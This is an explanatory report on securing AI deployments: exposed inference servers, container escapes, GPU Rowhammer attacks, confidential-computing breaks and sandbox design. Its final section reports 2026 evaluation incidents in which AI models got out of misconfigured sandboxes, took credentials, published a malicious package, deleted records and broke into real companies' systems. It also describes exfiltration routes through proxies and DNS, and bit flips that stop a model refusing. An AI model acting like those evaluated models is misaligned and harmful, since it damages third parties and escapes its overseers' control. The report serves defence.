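In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched for 15 frameworks using FOFA, a search engine for devices and services on the internet. Their search terms were based on features such as each framework's default port and web page title, and they checked some of the results by hand. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services. They then randomly sampled up to 384 services from each of 13 frameworks and sent them requests without a password.

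| Framework | What it does | Services found | Share of sample that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models on one's own machine | 155,423 | 80% |
| Open WebUI | Chat page, often used with Ollama | 37,242 | 0.5% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Writes and runs code in a browser | 24,531 | 14% |
| Gradio | Builds web demonstrations of models | 9,729 | 16% |
| vLLM | Inference server | 6,077 | 3% |

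Hou and colleagues give no overall share of services that would respond to requests from anyone, but applying each framework's rate to all of its services gives an estimate of about 133,000, or 43% of the services in those 13 frameworks. About 94% of these run Ollama, so a safer setup for Ollama would do more good than changes to all the other frameworks together.

Of the sampled Ollama servers, 75% listed their models and 57% responded to requests to generate text, which would let a stranger use the owner's hardware for free. The address for deleting models responded on 28% of the servers, but the team sent only harmless requests, so this doesn't prove that a stranger could have deleted anything. Jupyter servers revealed little more than a version number. Services that didn't respond may have a login or may not offer the interface that the team tried.

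More than 40% of all the services (129,811) accepted plain HTTP, which is unencrypted. Anyone along the network path can read or alter prompts and replies sent over it.

The total of 320,102 is rough. The search listed 6,206 services under a single sushi-related domain name, all at two internet addresses. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign of mass-produced installations, but it could also mean that there are far fewer separate systems. Counts also depend heavily on the search terms. Hou and colleagues found only 365 installations of Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests to models, while Oligo searched for Ray dashboards seven months later and found more than 200,000. The figures are also over a year and a half old, and some owners may have meant their services to be public.

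### What reaches a decoy

A count of open servers doesn't show how often anyone attacks them. To study that, Hammouchi and Lenzini, at the University of Luxembourg, used a honeypot, a decoy with no real users, so almost any visit is suspicious. Their decoy, InferD, imitates 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM and the LiteLLM gateway, but contains no model. It replies with prepared answers and records what the visitor was trying to do. It never runs anything a visitor sends, and an operating system rule blocks new outgoing connections, so an attacker cannot use the decoy to attack others.

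The decoy ran on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first requests arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the server. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, or about 430 a day. Most requests were shallow, and 64% asked only for the front page or the list of models. About 71% of the addresses sent only one request. Many of the addresses belonged to known scanning services.

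The serious attempts came from three addresses, which sent the imitation gateway 601 requests containing a hidden program. On a real, vulnerable gateway, the program would have searched the machine for passwords and cloud credentials and returned them in the reply to the attacker's request. An outbound allow list would not have blocked that reply, which is a good reason to stop such requests on the way in. A second version of the program, with extra functions for Microsoft's cloud, appeared three days after the first, so somebody was still developing it.

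These results show that strangers find a new AI server quickly and that a few use purpose-built tools. They don't show how often break-ins succeed, because a decoy can't be broken into the way a real server can, and one server in one place may attract unusual traffic. InferD does not imitate Ray, so the results can't be used to estimate how often Ray clusters are attacked. A careful attacker could also recognise the decoy by asking it a question that requires reasoning, or by noticing that answers arrive in milliseconds, and would then leave before doing anything worth recording.

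The decoy also held planted credentials, which nobody used. Hammouchi and Lenzini rightly treat this as a limitation of the experiment, because they had not spread the credentials where thieves look for them, and the program that might have collected them never ran.

### Four defences against incoming connections

The simplest defence is to make a service listen only on the machine's loopback address, which other machines cannot reach. If a gateway and an inference server run on the same machine, the inference server needs no other address. Hammouchi and Lenzini report that Ollama starts on the loopback address, but that operators who follow its instructions for serving several users open it to every network. Hou and colleagues describe it less precisely as public by default. Containers and port forwarding can also expose a service that its owner believes is local. A Ray cluster of many machines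 cannot use this defence, because the machines have to reach each other.

A Ray server that listens only on a local address can still be attacked. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains a flaw in Ray versions before 2.52.0 that allowed a malicious web page to send commands through a developer's browser to Ray on the same laptop. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

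Requiring a token at the service would stop that attack, because the web page doesn't have the token. It would also have blocked the first job in both ShadowRay waves, unless the attackers had stolen a token. However, Ray uses one token for the whole cluster, and it never expires. An eavesdropper can read the token on an unencrypted connection, so the connection also needs encryption.

The third defence is to put the service in a private network segment, which accepts connections only from chosen machines, as University Hospital Bonn did with its zones. Saglam advises drawing this boundary as tightly as the work allows, because Ray lets any machine inside it submit jobs. If staff need the dashboard from elsewhere, Oligo recommends a proxy, an intermediate server that checks their login before passing on requests.

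Finally, an organisation can scan all its internet addresses from outside, as an attacker would, which can find forgotten test servers that are on nobody's list. In March 2024, Anyscale released a tool for Ray users that checks whether an outside server can connect to a cluster's ports. It can miss an exposed cluster if a router forwards some other port to Ray, and a warning means only that something answered, which may require a login. For other software, the scanner that Yang and colleagues released recognises more than 75 AI components. Scans need repeating because one changed setting can expose a server.

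### Why a firewall alone is a single point of failure

Before Ray had a login, a cluster behind a firewall had no other protection. One wrong firewall rule was enough to give a stranger control of every machine, because nothing behind the firewall would have blocked the stranger's job. Even a correct firewall doesn't stop an attacker who is already on the internal network, for example through an employee's infected laptop. It also doesn't stop the browser attack, because the command comes from the developer's own machine and never has to cross the firewall as an incoming connection.

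A second barrier helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that one cluster in 50 has a bad firewall rule and one in 20 has its login switched off. If these faults are independent, only one cluster in 1,000 has both. If a popular installation template causes both faults at once, as many as one in 50 could have both, in which case the login would add no protection.

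Ray's security page now describes token authentication as an addition to a controlled network and warns against using it as a substitute. This addresses Anyscale's earlier concern about false confidence only if operators check the authentication and the network controls separately. They need to test authentication from inside the network, because a firewall can block an outside test even when authentication is off.

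## Container escapes and memory faults on shared GPU servers

GPU servers are expensive, so cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine. Logins and firewalls keep strangers out but don't separate these customers from each other, so each customer depends on the barriers between the programs. Since 2025, researchers have found ways through both the software barriers and the memory hardware underneath.

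### A flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

A container cannot use a GPU until software on the host, the machine that runs the container, gives it access. On many servers with NVIDIA cards, the Container Toolkit does this. Whenever a container starts, a helper program from the toolkit runs on the host, outside the container and with full administrator rights, and sets up access to the GPU driver.

In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in this helper, CVE-2025-23266. Every container starts from an image, which holds a program and settings chosen by whoever built the image. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the helper inherited those settings when it started. Some settings make a program load extra code at startup, and the helper would accept that code from the image's files. An attacker who built a malicious image could therefore run a program on the host as an administrator.

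An administrator on the host can read and change every container on it. The danger was greatest in cloud services that let customers run their own images on shared GPUs, because one malicious customer could have copied or altered the data and models of all the others. A firewall would not have helped, because the image arrives by a route the customer is allowed to use. On 18 July 2025, the day after Wiz's announcement, CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025).

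The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates it "Important" instead of "Critical", mainly because of what an attacker needs beforehand. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), the attacker must already be able to run low-privilege code on the target. How much this requirement limits attacks depends on the server. At a hospital where staff choose every image, an attacker must first get a malicious image past them, perhaps by compromising a public collection of images. On a platform that rents out GPUs, every customer meets the requirement because customers run their own code.

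NVIDIA published a fix in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit on 15 July 2025, two months after Wiz reported the flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. Operators who could not update immediately could turn off the one feature that used the vulnerable helper. Sources disagree about whether the flaw is fixed in version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across many machines. ADGM, the financial centre in Abu Dhabi, lists that version as fixed, while Wiz lists it as affected. Operators can settle this by checking which version of the toolkit is running.

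The helper lacked a small safeguard. It was on the trusted side of a trust boundary, so it should have discarded any settings from the untrusted side. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine would have contained the damage despite the flaw, because the attacker would have gained administrator control only of their own machine.

### Similar flaws in other startup programs

The same NVIDIA bulletin covered a flaw in how a second helper handled file paths. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23267* explains that a crafted image could make the helper follow a link to the wrong file, which might corrupt data. Wiz had also found an earlier flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that allowed a complete takeover of the host. NVIDIA's first fix for that flaw could be bypassed, so the company issued a second in February 2025 under CVE-2025-23359.

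This problem has affected runc as well as NVIDIA's software. Docker and many other container systems use runc to start containers, and in November 2025 its maintainers disclosed three flaws. A malicious container could swap a file for a link while runc was preparing the container, and so gain access to protected parts of the host.

All of these flaws arise during startup, when a privileged program outside the container handles files or settings from inside it. The attack is over before the container is running, so it can succeed even if the running container is properly isolated. Wiz reports that it used similar escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate, which runs AI models for other companies, and at the cloud company DigitalOcean.

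### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

The agencies' 2024 guidance accepts either containers or virtual machines for running models. Wiz, however, argues that containers are not a strong barrier and that a service with many customers needs at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation.

Programs in an ordinary container send system calls, such as requests to open a file or use the network, directly to the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw exposes every container on the machine.

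Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set to the host. An attacker usually has to break out of gVisor's kernel and then get past the host's. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found in *The True Cost of Containing* that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that opening and closing files on one kind of external storage took 216 times as long. Google has since reworked gVisor's file handling, and a model that spends its time on GPU arithmetic makes relatively few system calls, so an inference server would probably slow down much less. The GPU is the weak point in this barrier, because gVisor checks GPU requests against a list and forwards the permitted ones to NVIDIA's driver on the host, where a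 flaw could still let an attacker through.

A lightweight virtual machine has only a few simulated devices, which leaves less code to attack. Amazon's version is Firecracker. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker* that each virtual machine starts in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. Amazon designed it for short jobs on ordinary processors and did not include a way to give a virtual machine access to a GPU. Kata Containers, an open-source alternative, can provide that access when it uses a hypervisor with more features.

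The hypervisor can assign a whole physical GPU to a full virtual machine. In *GPU Passthrough Performance*, Walters, Younge and colleagues (2014) measured 98% to 100% of normal speed for this arrangement under the KVM hypervisor. The test is old, but the reason for the result still applies, which is that programs in the virtual machine communicate with the assigned card almost directly. The arrangement relies on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device can read or write.

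| | Shared with the host | What a break-out requires | Reported cost | Access to a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Kernel and GPU driver | A flaw in the kernel, the driver or a startup helper | Little; the usual baseline | Through the host's driver |
| gVisor | GPU driver and a small part of the kernel | Flaws in both kernels, or one in the driver | Simple system calls at least 2.2 times as slow (2019) | Filtered requests to the host's driver |
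| Lightweight virtual machine | Small hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor | Under 125 ms to start, under 5 MB of memory (2020) | None in Firecracker's original design; possible with Kata |
| Full virtual machine | Larger hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor or its simulated devices | Up to 2% of GPU speed (2014) | A whole card |

A stronger barrier protects less if a privileged helper runs outside it. If a vulnerable version of NVIDIA's helper prepared a gVisor container from the host, the attack could succeed before gVisor's kernel ran any of the customer's program. With full virtual machines, the helper can run inside each customer's machine, where an escape leads only to that customer's own kernel.

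### GPUHammer and the first flipped bits

Every barrier in the table depends on memory keeping what programs write to it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads one row often enough within a few thousandths of a second, neighbouring rows can lose charge and some of their bits can flip. This fault, called Rowhammer, can change data that the program has no permission to access. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it in the memory of a discrete NVIDIA graphics card.

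The University of Toronto team tested the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory that cloud companies also rent out; the A100, a server card; and a laptop version of the RTX 3080. They attacked four memory banks (the separate blocks that make up a chip) on each card, for about 30 hours per bank. They caused eight bit flips on the A6000, at least one in every bank, and none on the other two cards. The A6000's memory has a defence that refreshes the neighbours of frequently accessed rows, but it seems to track only 16 rows per bank, and the team got past it by adding decoy rows.

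The attack assumes that two customers take turns on one GPU, an arrangement known as time-slicing. The attacker looks for weak cells in their own share of the memory, then releases the section containing one just as the victim's program asks for space. If the memory manager reuses released space immediately, it puts the victim's weights there, and the attacker reads the neighbouring rows repeatedly until the bit flips. The attacker must be able to run their own code on the GPU, which someone who can only send prompts to a model can't do.

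Lin and colleagues tried the attack on five image-recognition models that store their weights as 16-bit numbers. They made 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst damage. The figures below show how often each model's first guess was right before and after one particular bit flip.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
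| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

The test images fall into 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. Choosing the worst of 50 attempts exaggerates the effect of a typical flip, but less than one might expect, since eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The position of the bit mattered far more than the number of attempts. Two of the four flips the team tried ruined the models' accuracy, while the other two lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

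### How one flip turns 0.01 into 655

A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*. For ordinary positive values, the number is

2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

To store a weight of 0.01, the computer sets *e* to 8, which is 01000 in binary, and *f* to 287. The weight is then 2^−7 × 1.28, or 0.01. If the top bit of the exponent flips, 01000 becomes 11000, which is 24. The weight becomes 2^9 × 1.28, or about 655. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, so it multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536.

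A model adds up many small products of weights and inputs, so one weight of 655 can outweigh all the others, and the error then passes into every later layer. One of the harmless flips hit a bit in the middle of the fraction, where it would change 0.01 only to about 0.0105.

An attacker can do this to nearly any weight, because the top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2. Many language models use a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. The top one is in the same position in memory, and flipping it would turn 0.01 into a number with 37 digits.

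Evidence about language models comes mostly from simulations. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that breaks a large language model with a single, carefully chosen bit flip. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) separates experiments in which researchers change any bit they like from those that use physical Rowhammer, where the attacker can flip only the memory's weak cells. It lists PrisonBreak, an attack that used several flips in GPU memory to stop a language model from refusing harmful requests, as physical. A model in that state would still answer ordinary questions, so its owner would be slower to notice the tampering than if its accuracy had collapsed.

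### The price of error correction

Error-correcting memory would have stopped the 2025 attack. It stores check bits alongside the data, which let the card repair one flipped bit in each small block and detect two. All eight flips that Lin and colleagues found were single-bit.

The A6000 has this feature, but owners often leave it off because it uses part of the memory and slows the card. In the team's tests, it took about 6.5% of the memory (roughly 3 GB on this card) and slowed data transfer by up to 12% and machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. These losses are modest for a hospital with one server. A cloud company that lost 10% of its speed would need about 11% more cards to do the same work, which is a real expense if it has thousands of them.

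NVIDIA advised customers in July 2025 to turn on error correction after a demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on GPUs, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell cards that have error correction inside the memory chips use it automatically.

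### From damaged weights to control of the server

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to attack a GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data sits in memory and keep programs from accessing one another's data. The page tables are stored in the same memory as everything else. The researchers flipped a bit in a page table so that the attacker's program could rewrite its own entries and then read or change anything on the card. They copied secret encryption keys and the weights of a language model. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero without altering any weights. Checking the weight files, or even the weights in memory, would not have revealed the change.

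The same attack gave the team control of the whole server. NVIDIA's driver runs on the host with full privileges and keeps some of its working data where the GPU can write to it. By corrupting that data, they made the driver write to protected parts of the host's memory. The IOMMU didn't prevent this, because the GPU wrote only where it had permission. Like the Container Toolkit, the driver accepted data from a less trusted source without checking it properly.

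Two other attacks from April 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also took over the host but worked only with the IOMMU off, which is the default on many machines, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Error correction would have blocked all three attacks, but it was often off, and the GPUBreach team found two cloud companies that rented out vulnerable types of card with it off by default. Google paid the team a $600 reward, and NVIDIA said it might update its security notice.

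In August, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to produce far more bit flips than earlier attacks, so error correction is no longer a sufficient defence. Earlier attacks spent as much effort on decoy rows as on the rows next to the target. The new method concentrates on the rows next to the target and avoids a GPU feature that merges repeated requests. On an A6000, GPUHammer had found the equivalent of 16 flips per gigabyte, and GPUThor found 114,488. On an A5000, GPUThor found more than 377,000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that a takeover that needed 21.9 hours with the older method took 1.1 minutes with the new one.

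With so many flips, some fall in the same small block. Across four types of card with error correction off, the team found 387 double flips, which the check bits would detect but could not repair, and two triple flips. A triple flip is worse because it can register as a single error, causing the card to "correct" the wrong bit and continue with false data.

They then turned on error correction on the A6000, the only card where they could, because the others belonged to a cloud company that didn't offer the option. Double bit flips crashed the card about once an hour. Recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker could keep a card out of use for about a quarter of the time. After nine such errors in one memory bank, the card also reports itself as defective.

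The team could still take control of the host with a double flip, because the card takes about ten milliseconds to stop the responsible program after detecting one, and the attack takes less than one millisecond. This route works only if the IOMMU is off. A triple flip causes no alarm or crash, and the team used one to become administrator of the host even with both defences on. Preparation took four days and the attack less than two minutes. This last result depends on a single usable triple flip on a single card, so it can't be used to estimate how often the combined defences would fail.

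NVIDIA now recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together. According to a summary of its advice by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, operators should also watch for unusual numbers of memory errors and review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone will not solve the problem. Monitoring should catch a clumsy attacker, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a triple flip doesn't trigger the repair mechanism that would otherwise leave a trace.

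The team found no bit flips on the newer workstation cards it tested or on the cards with HBM, the stacked memory in most large AI servers. These cards may still prove vulnerable. The A6000 also looked nearly immune in 2025, but the later attack caused about 7,000 times as many flips on the same type of card.

How the operator divides the GPU therefore matters as much as the memory settings. With time-slicing, data from different customers can sit in neighbouring rows of memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate section of the memory, while assigning a whole card to one customer means that nobody else shares its memory. Lin and colleagues expect both to prevent one customer from flipping another's bits as GPUHammer did. Assigning a whole card to a full virtual machine should also limit an attack on the driver, because the driver then runs in the customer's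 kernel instead of the host's. In an ordinary container on a vulnerable card, malicious code hidden in a downloaded package could still take over the host, even if nobody else rents the machine.

### Keeping data from the owner of the machine

Containers and virtual machines protect the host from its customers, but a hospital that rents a server may also need to protect its data from the cloud company's administrators and anyone who has broken into their accounts. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to reduce how much customers have to trust the host. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected program or virtual machine, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. Intel's older version, SGX, protects part of a program, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

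Encryption would be of little use if the customer couldn't tell a protected machine from an imitation. Remote attestation is meant to settle this before any secrets leave the customer's hands:

1. The processor makes a hash of the software in the protected machine.
2. It signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the manufacturer can vouch for.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.
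4. If both are right, the customer sends the key that unlocks the weights or patient records.

NVIDIA's recent server GPUs can produce their own report. One protected virtual machine gets the whole card, and the data passing between them is encrypted. The H100, the first of these GPUs, does not encrypt its own memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and is hard to tap.

If the hardware works as intended, confidential computing prevents a dishonest administrator from reading the weights or the prompts, or from replacing the software without changing the hash. It would also have reduced the damage from CVE-2025-23266, because an intruder with full control of the host would have found only encrypted memory. It can't keep the service running if the host switches it off, and it doesn't protect against poisoned documents or flaws in the protected software. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and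 colleagues (2026), who study TDX, point out that the host and the protected machine still share physical hardware, and that this sharing can leave indirect signs of what the software is doing.

### Attacks on encrypted memory

Since 2025 several groups have attacked memory encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, and puts the price of the boards at $50 to $1,000. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location, which breaks the separation between protected and unprotected data. Both projects used an older type of memory, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to DDR5, the type in current servers, with second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put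 the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

TEE.fail exploits the way Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled value, so an eavesdropper who can't read the value can still tell when it appears again. Chuang and colleagues used this to attack a program that signs messages. The program fills a table with known numbers, then looks up entries in an order that depends on its secret key. The team recorded the scrambled table and matched each later lookup to an entry, which revealed the key piece by piece.

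The keys they recovered included the Intel key used to certify a machine's attestation reports, which they took from a fully updated machine. With it they could sign a convincing report for a computer that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running AI software without protection, by presenting a GPU report from someone else's computer as their own. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted data from the hypervisor.

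The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update to existing processors could change the way they encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also states that a fix requires new hardware. It adds that Intel's older consumer version of SGX resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection on servers to encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

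The companies had said from the start that operators must provide physical security, much as Anyscale had told Ray's users to provide a firewall. But some customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator. For a hospital that rents from a large cloud company, the remaining risk is fairly small, since an attacker would have to open a server in a guarded building and fit a device to it, which an administrator working remotely or a criminal with a stolen password can't do.

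Forged reports are a wider problem because an attacker can take the key from any suitable machine. A dishonest hosting company could buy one genuine server, extract its key, and show valid-looking reports to customers whose data sits on unprotected machines. Customers therefore need evidence of where the processor is as well as a valid signature. Chuang and colleagues report that several services now check that a machine is in a known cloud, or are introducing lists of individual processors in places they trust.

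*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a way to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone, so guarding the building doesn't prevent it. The attack first runs unauthorised code on the small security processor inside the chip, then uses a second flaw to read the secret from the chip's fuses. AMD's processors derive the keys that sign attestation reports from this secret, so whoever holds it can make a compromised machine appear fully up to date. An update can't replace the secret, because the factory set it permanently in the fuses. But AMD certifies each generation of processors separately, so a customer can refuse to send secrets to any machine whose report comes from a Milan chip.

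## Test environments connected to the internet by mistake

Containers and virtual machines separate a program from other programs on the same machine, but network rules are needed to keep it off the internet. In 2026 a mistake in those rules let models from four AI companies reach real organisations' systems during security tests. The models got out through an unguarded connection, whereas strangers had used one to get into the open Ray clusters.

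Before releasing a model, developers usually want to know how well it can attack computer systems. Testers often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they hide a piece of information on a simulated network and instruct the model to break in and find it. The model works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Because it runs without the filters that would block hacking in the released product, people outside the test are protected mainly by the sandbox's network separation.

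### What Anthropic found

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, began reviewing records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its own models had escaped from a test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and staff halted all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day they had found three incidents. On 27 July they notified Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, and began contacting the three affected organisations. The two they reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic made the incidents public on 30 July.

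In every case, the model had internet access even though its instructions stated that it did not. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It concedes that carefully checking every network path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to enter that company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it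 identified the target as real.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reports a fourth incident that was missing from its first count, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January. It also reports that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. The July search had covered 141,006 test runs but overlooked a further set that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Because the fourth incident happened in January, at least some tests had been going online for about six months before anybody noticed.

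### The same fault at Google, Meta and OpenAI

Irregular also tested models for other developers. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that a model had broken into a real website, and OpenAI published the case on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). Meta confirmed a similar incident the next day, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems.

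Google took longer to acknowledge its incidents publicly. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal revealed them. Google had felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

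Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to a background check that missed the real web address. Models from several developers then attacked the same site, so adding up the developers' reports would count that victim more than once, and Irregular gives no total. The company says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and it traces all the public disclosures to a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one, and that outsiders can't verify any of Irregular's account.

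The disagreement affects which fix to choose. Better checks on fictional names would have protected the company with the matching address, but they would not have prevented the PyPI incident or the scanning of 9,000 targets. All of these incidents involved an open internet connection.

It is also unclear who made the mistake that led to that connection. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that these tests typically had internet access, and that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures. If so, a written list of each test's permitted connections, approved by both companies, might have revealed the mistake before the tests began.

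### Closing the way out and checking that it is closed

The first step is to block outgoing traffic by default, so that a forgotten setting leaves the environment disconnected. The firewall must be outside the sandbox, because a model with administrator rights inside the sandbox could otherwise change its rules. Anthropic had already introduced default blocking on its own computing clusters as part of a security effort that began in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that effort failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

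An outbound allow list permits only the few connections the work requires. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to allow only one by default, to the interface the test uses to send requests to the model. A hospital's list would be longer, but each entry should still be narrow. An entry that covers a cloud company's whole range of addresses also permits connections to every other customer of that company.

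Programs in a sandbox often need to install software packages, which is a common reason for leaving a path to the internet open. Testers can instead copy the packages to a server inside the sandbox beforehand, record their hashes, and disconnect that server from the internet. If the model tries to install a package that isn't there, the installation fails and a person decides whether to add it. This takes time, and Irregular describes a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours as typical for its tests.

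Real credentials should stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic's new rules apply this to the keys for the model's account. A small relay outside the sandbox can add the key to each approved request, so a program inside can use the account but can't read the key. This would not have prevented the 2026 incidents, in which the models used their victims' credentials, but it limits what a program that gets out can take with it.

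The next step is to test the separation, which nobody had done adequately in these cases. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox tries to reach several outside addresses that the tester controls, by both domain name and IP address, through every network connection the machine has. The run starts only if all the attempts fail. The script should also try one permitted connection and require it to succeed, since a broken script could otherwise make the sandbox look isolated when it isn't. Anthropic now wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

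Such a check would have been far more likely to find the problem than reading transcripts afterwards. At a rate of one incident in 10,000 runs, someone who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 1% chance of finding one. A single attempt to connect would have revealed the open connection, because it was there whether or not the model used it.

Finally, any outside connection that isn't on the list should set off an alarm and end the run. A sealed sandbox should have no unlisted connections, so the alarm can go off at the first one, whatever the model is doing. Irregular argues that its logs were hard to monitor because a hacking test is full of activity that looks like an attack. That is true of the model's commands, but this alarm wouldn't depend on them. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, which left time to act. Experts interviewed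 by CNBC also thought that monitoring could have caught the connection in time, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how an alarm can work when test agents are given internet access deliberately, in this case to make the exercise realistic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, and then found that agents had taken unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. OpenAI, whose model was one of those involved, reports that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. But the evaluation had started three days earlier. An alarm triggered by an unusual pattern will usually sound later than one triggered by the first connection to an unlisted destination.

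### Why a permitted server can still be a way out

An allow list controls where a connection goes but not what happens at the other end. Many organisations install packages through a proxy, a server that keeps copies of packages and fetches missing ones from the internet. The sandbox can reach only the proxy, but the proxy can reach the internet, so the sandbox stays isolated only as long as the proxy does nothing except fetch packages. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models in its July escape got out of this kind of environment through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy.

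Even a proxy that works correctly may forward the names of the packages that the sandbox requests, and those names can carry information out. Connecting directly to a public package repository such as PyPI is riskier. Anyone with an account can publish there, so allowing that one address lets the sandbox download packages from strangers. If the firewall also allows uploads, a program in the sandbox can publish packages that people outside may install.

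Name lookup is easier to overlook. Before a program connects to a web address, it queries a name server for the matching numerical address. If the local name server doesn't have the answer, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches the server responsible for that domain. Whoever runs that server can read the query and choose the reply. A program that can't open any outside connections can therefore still send out small amounts of data in the names it looks up, and receive some in the replies. A firewall that monitors only the sandbox's direct connections will miss this, because the traffic comes from the local name server.

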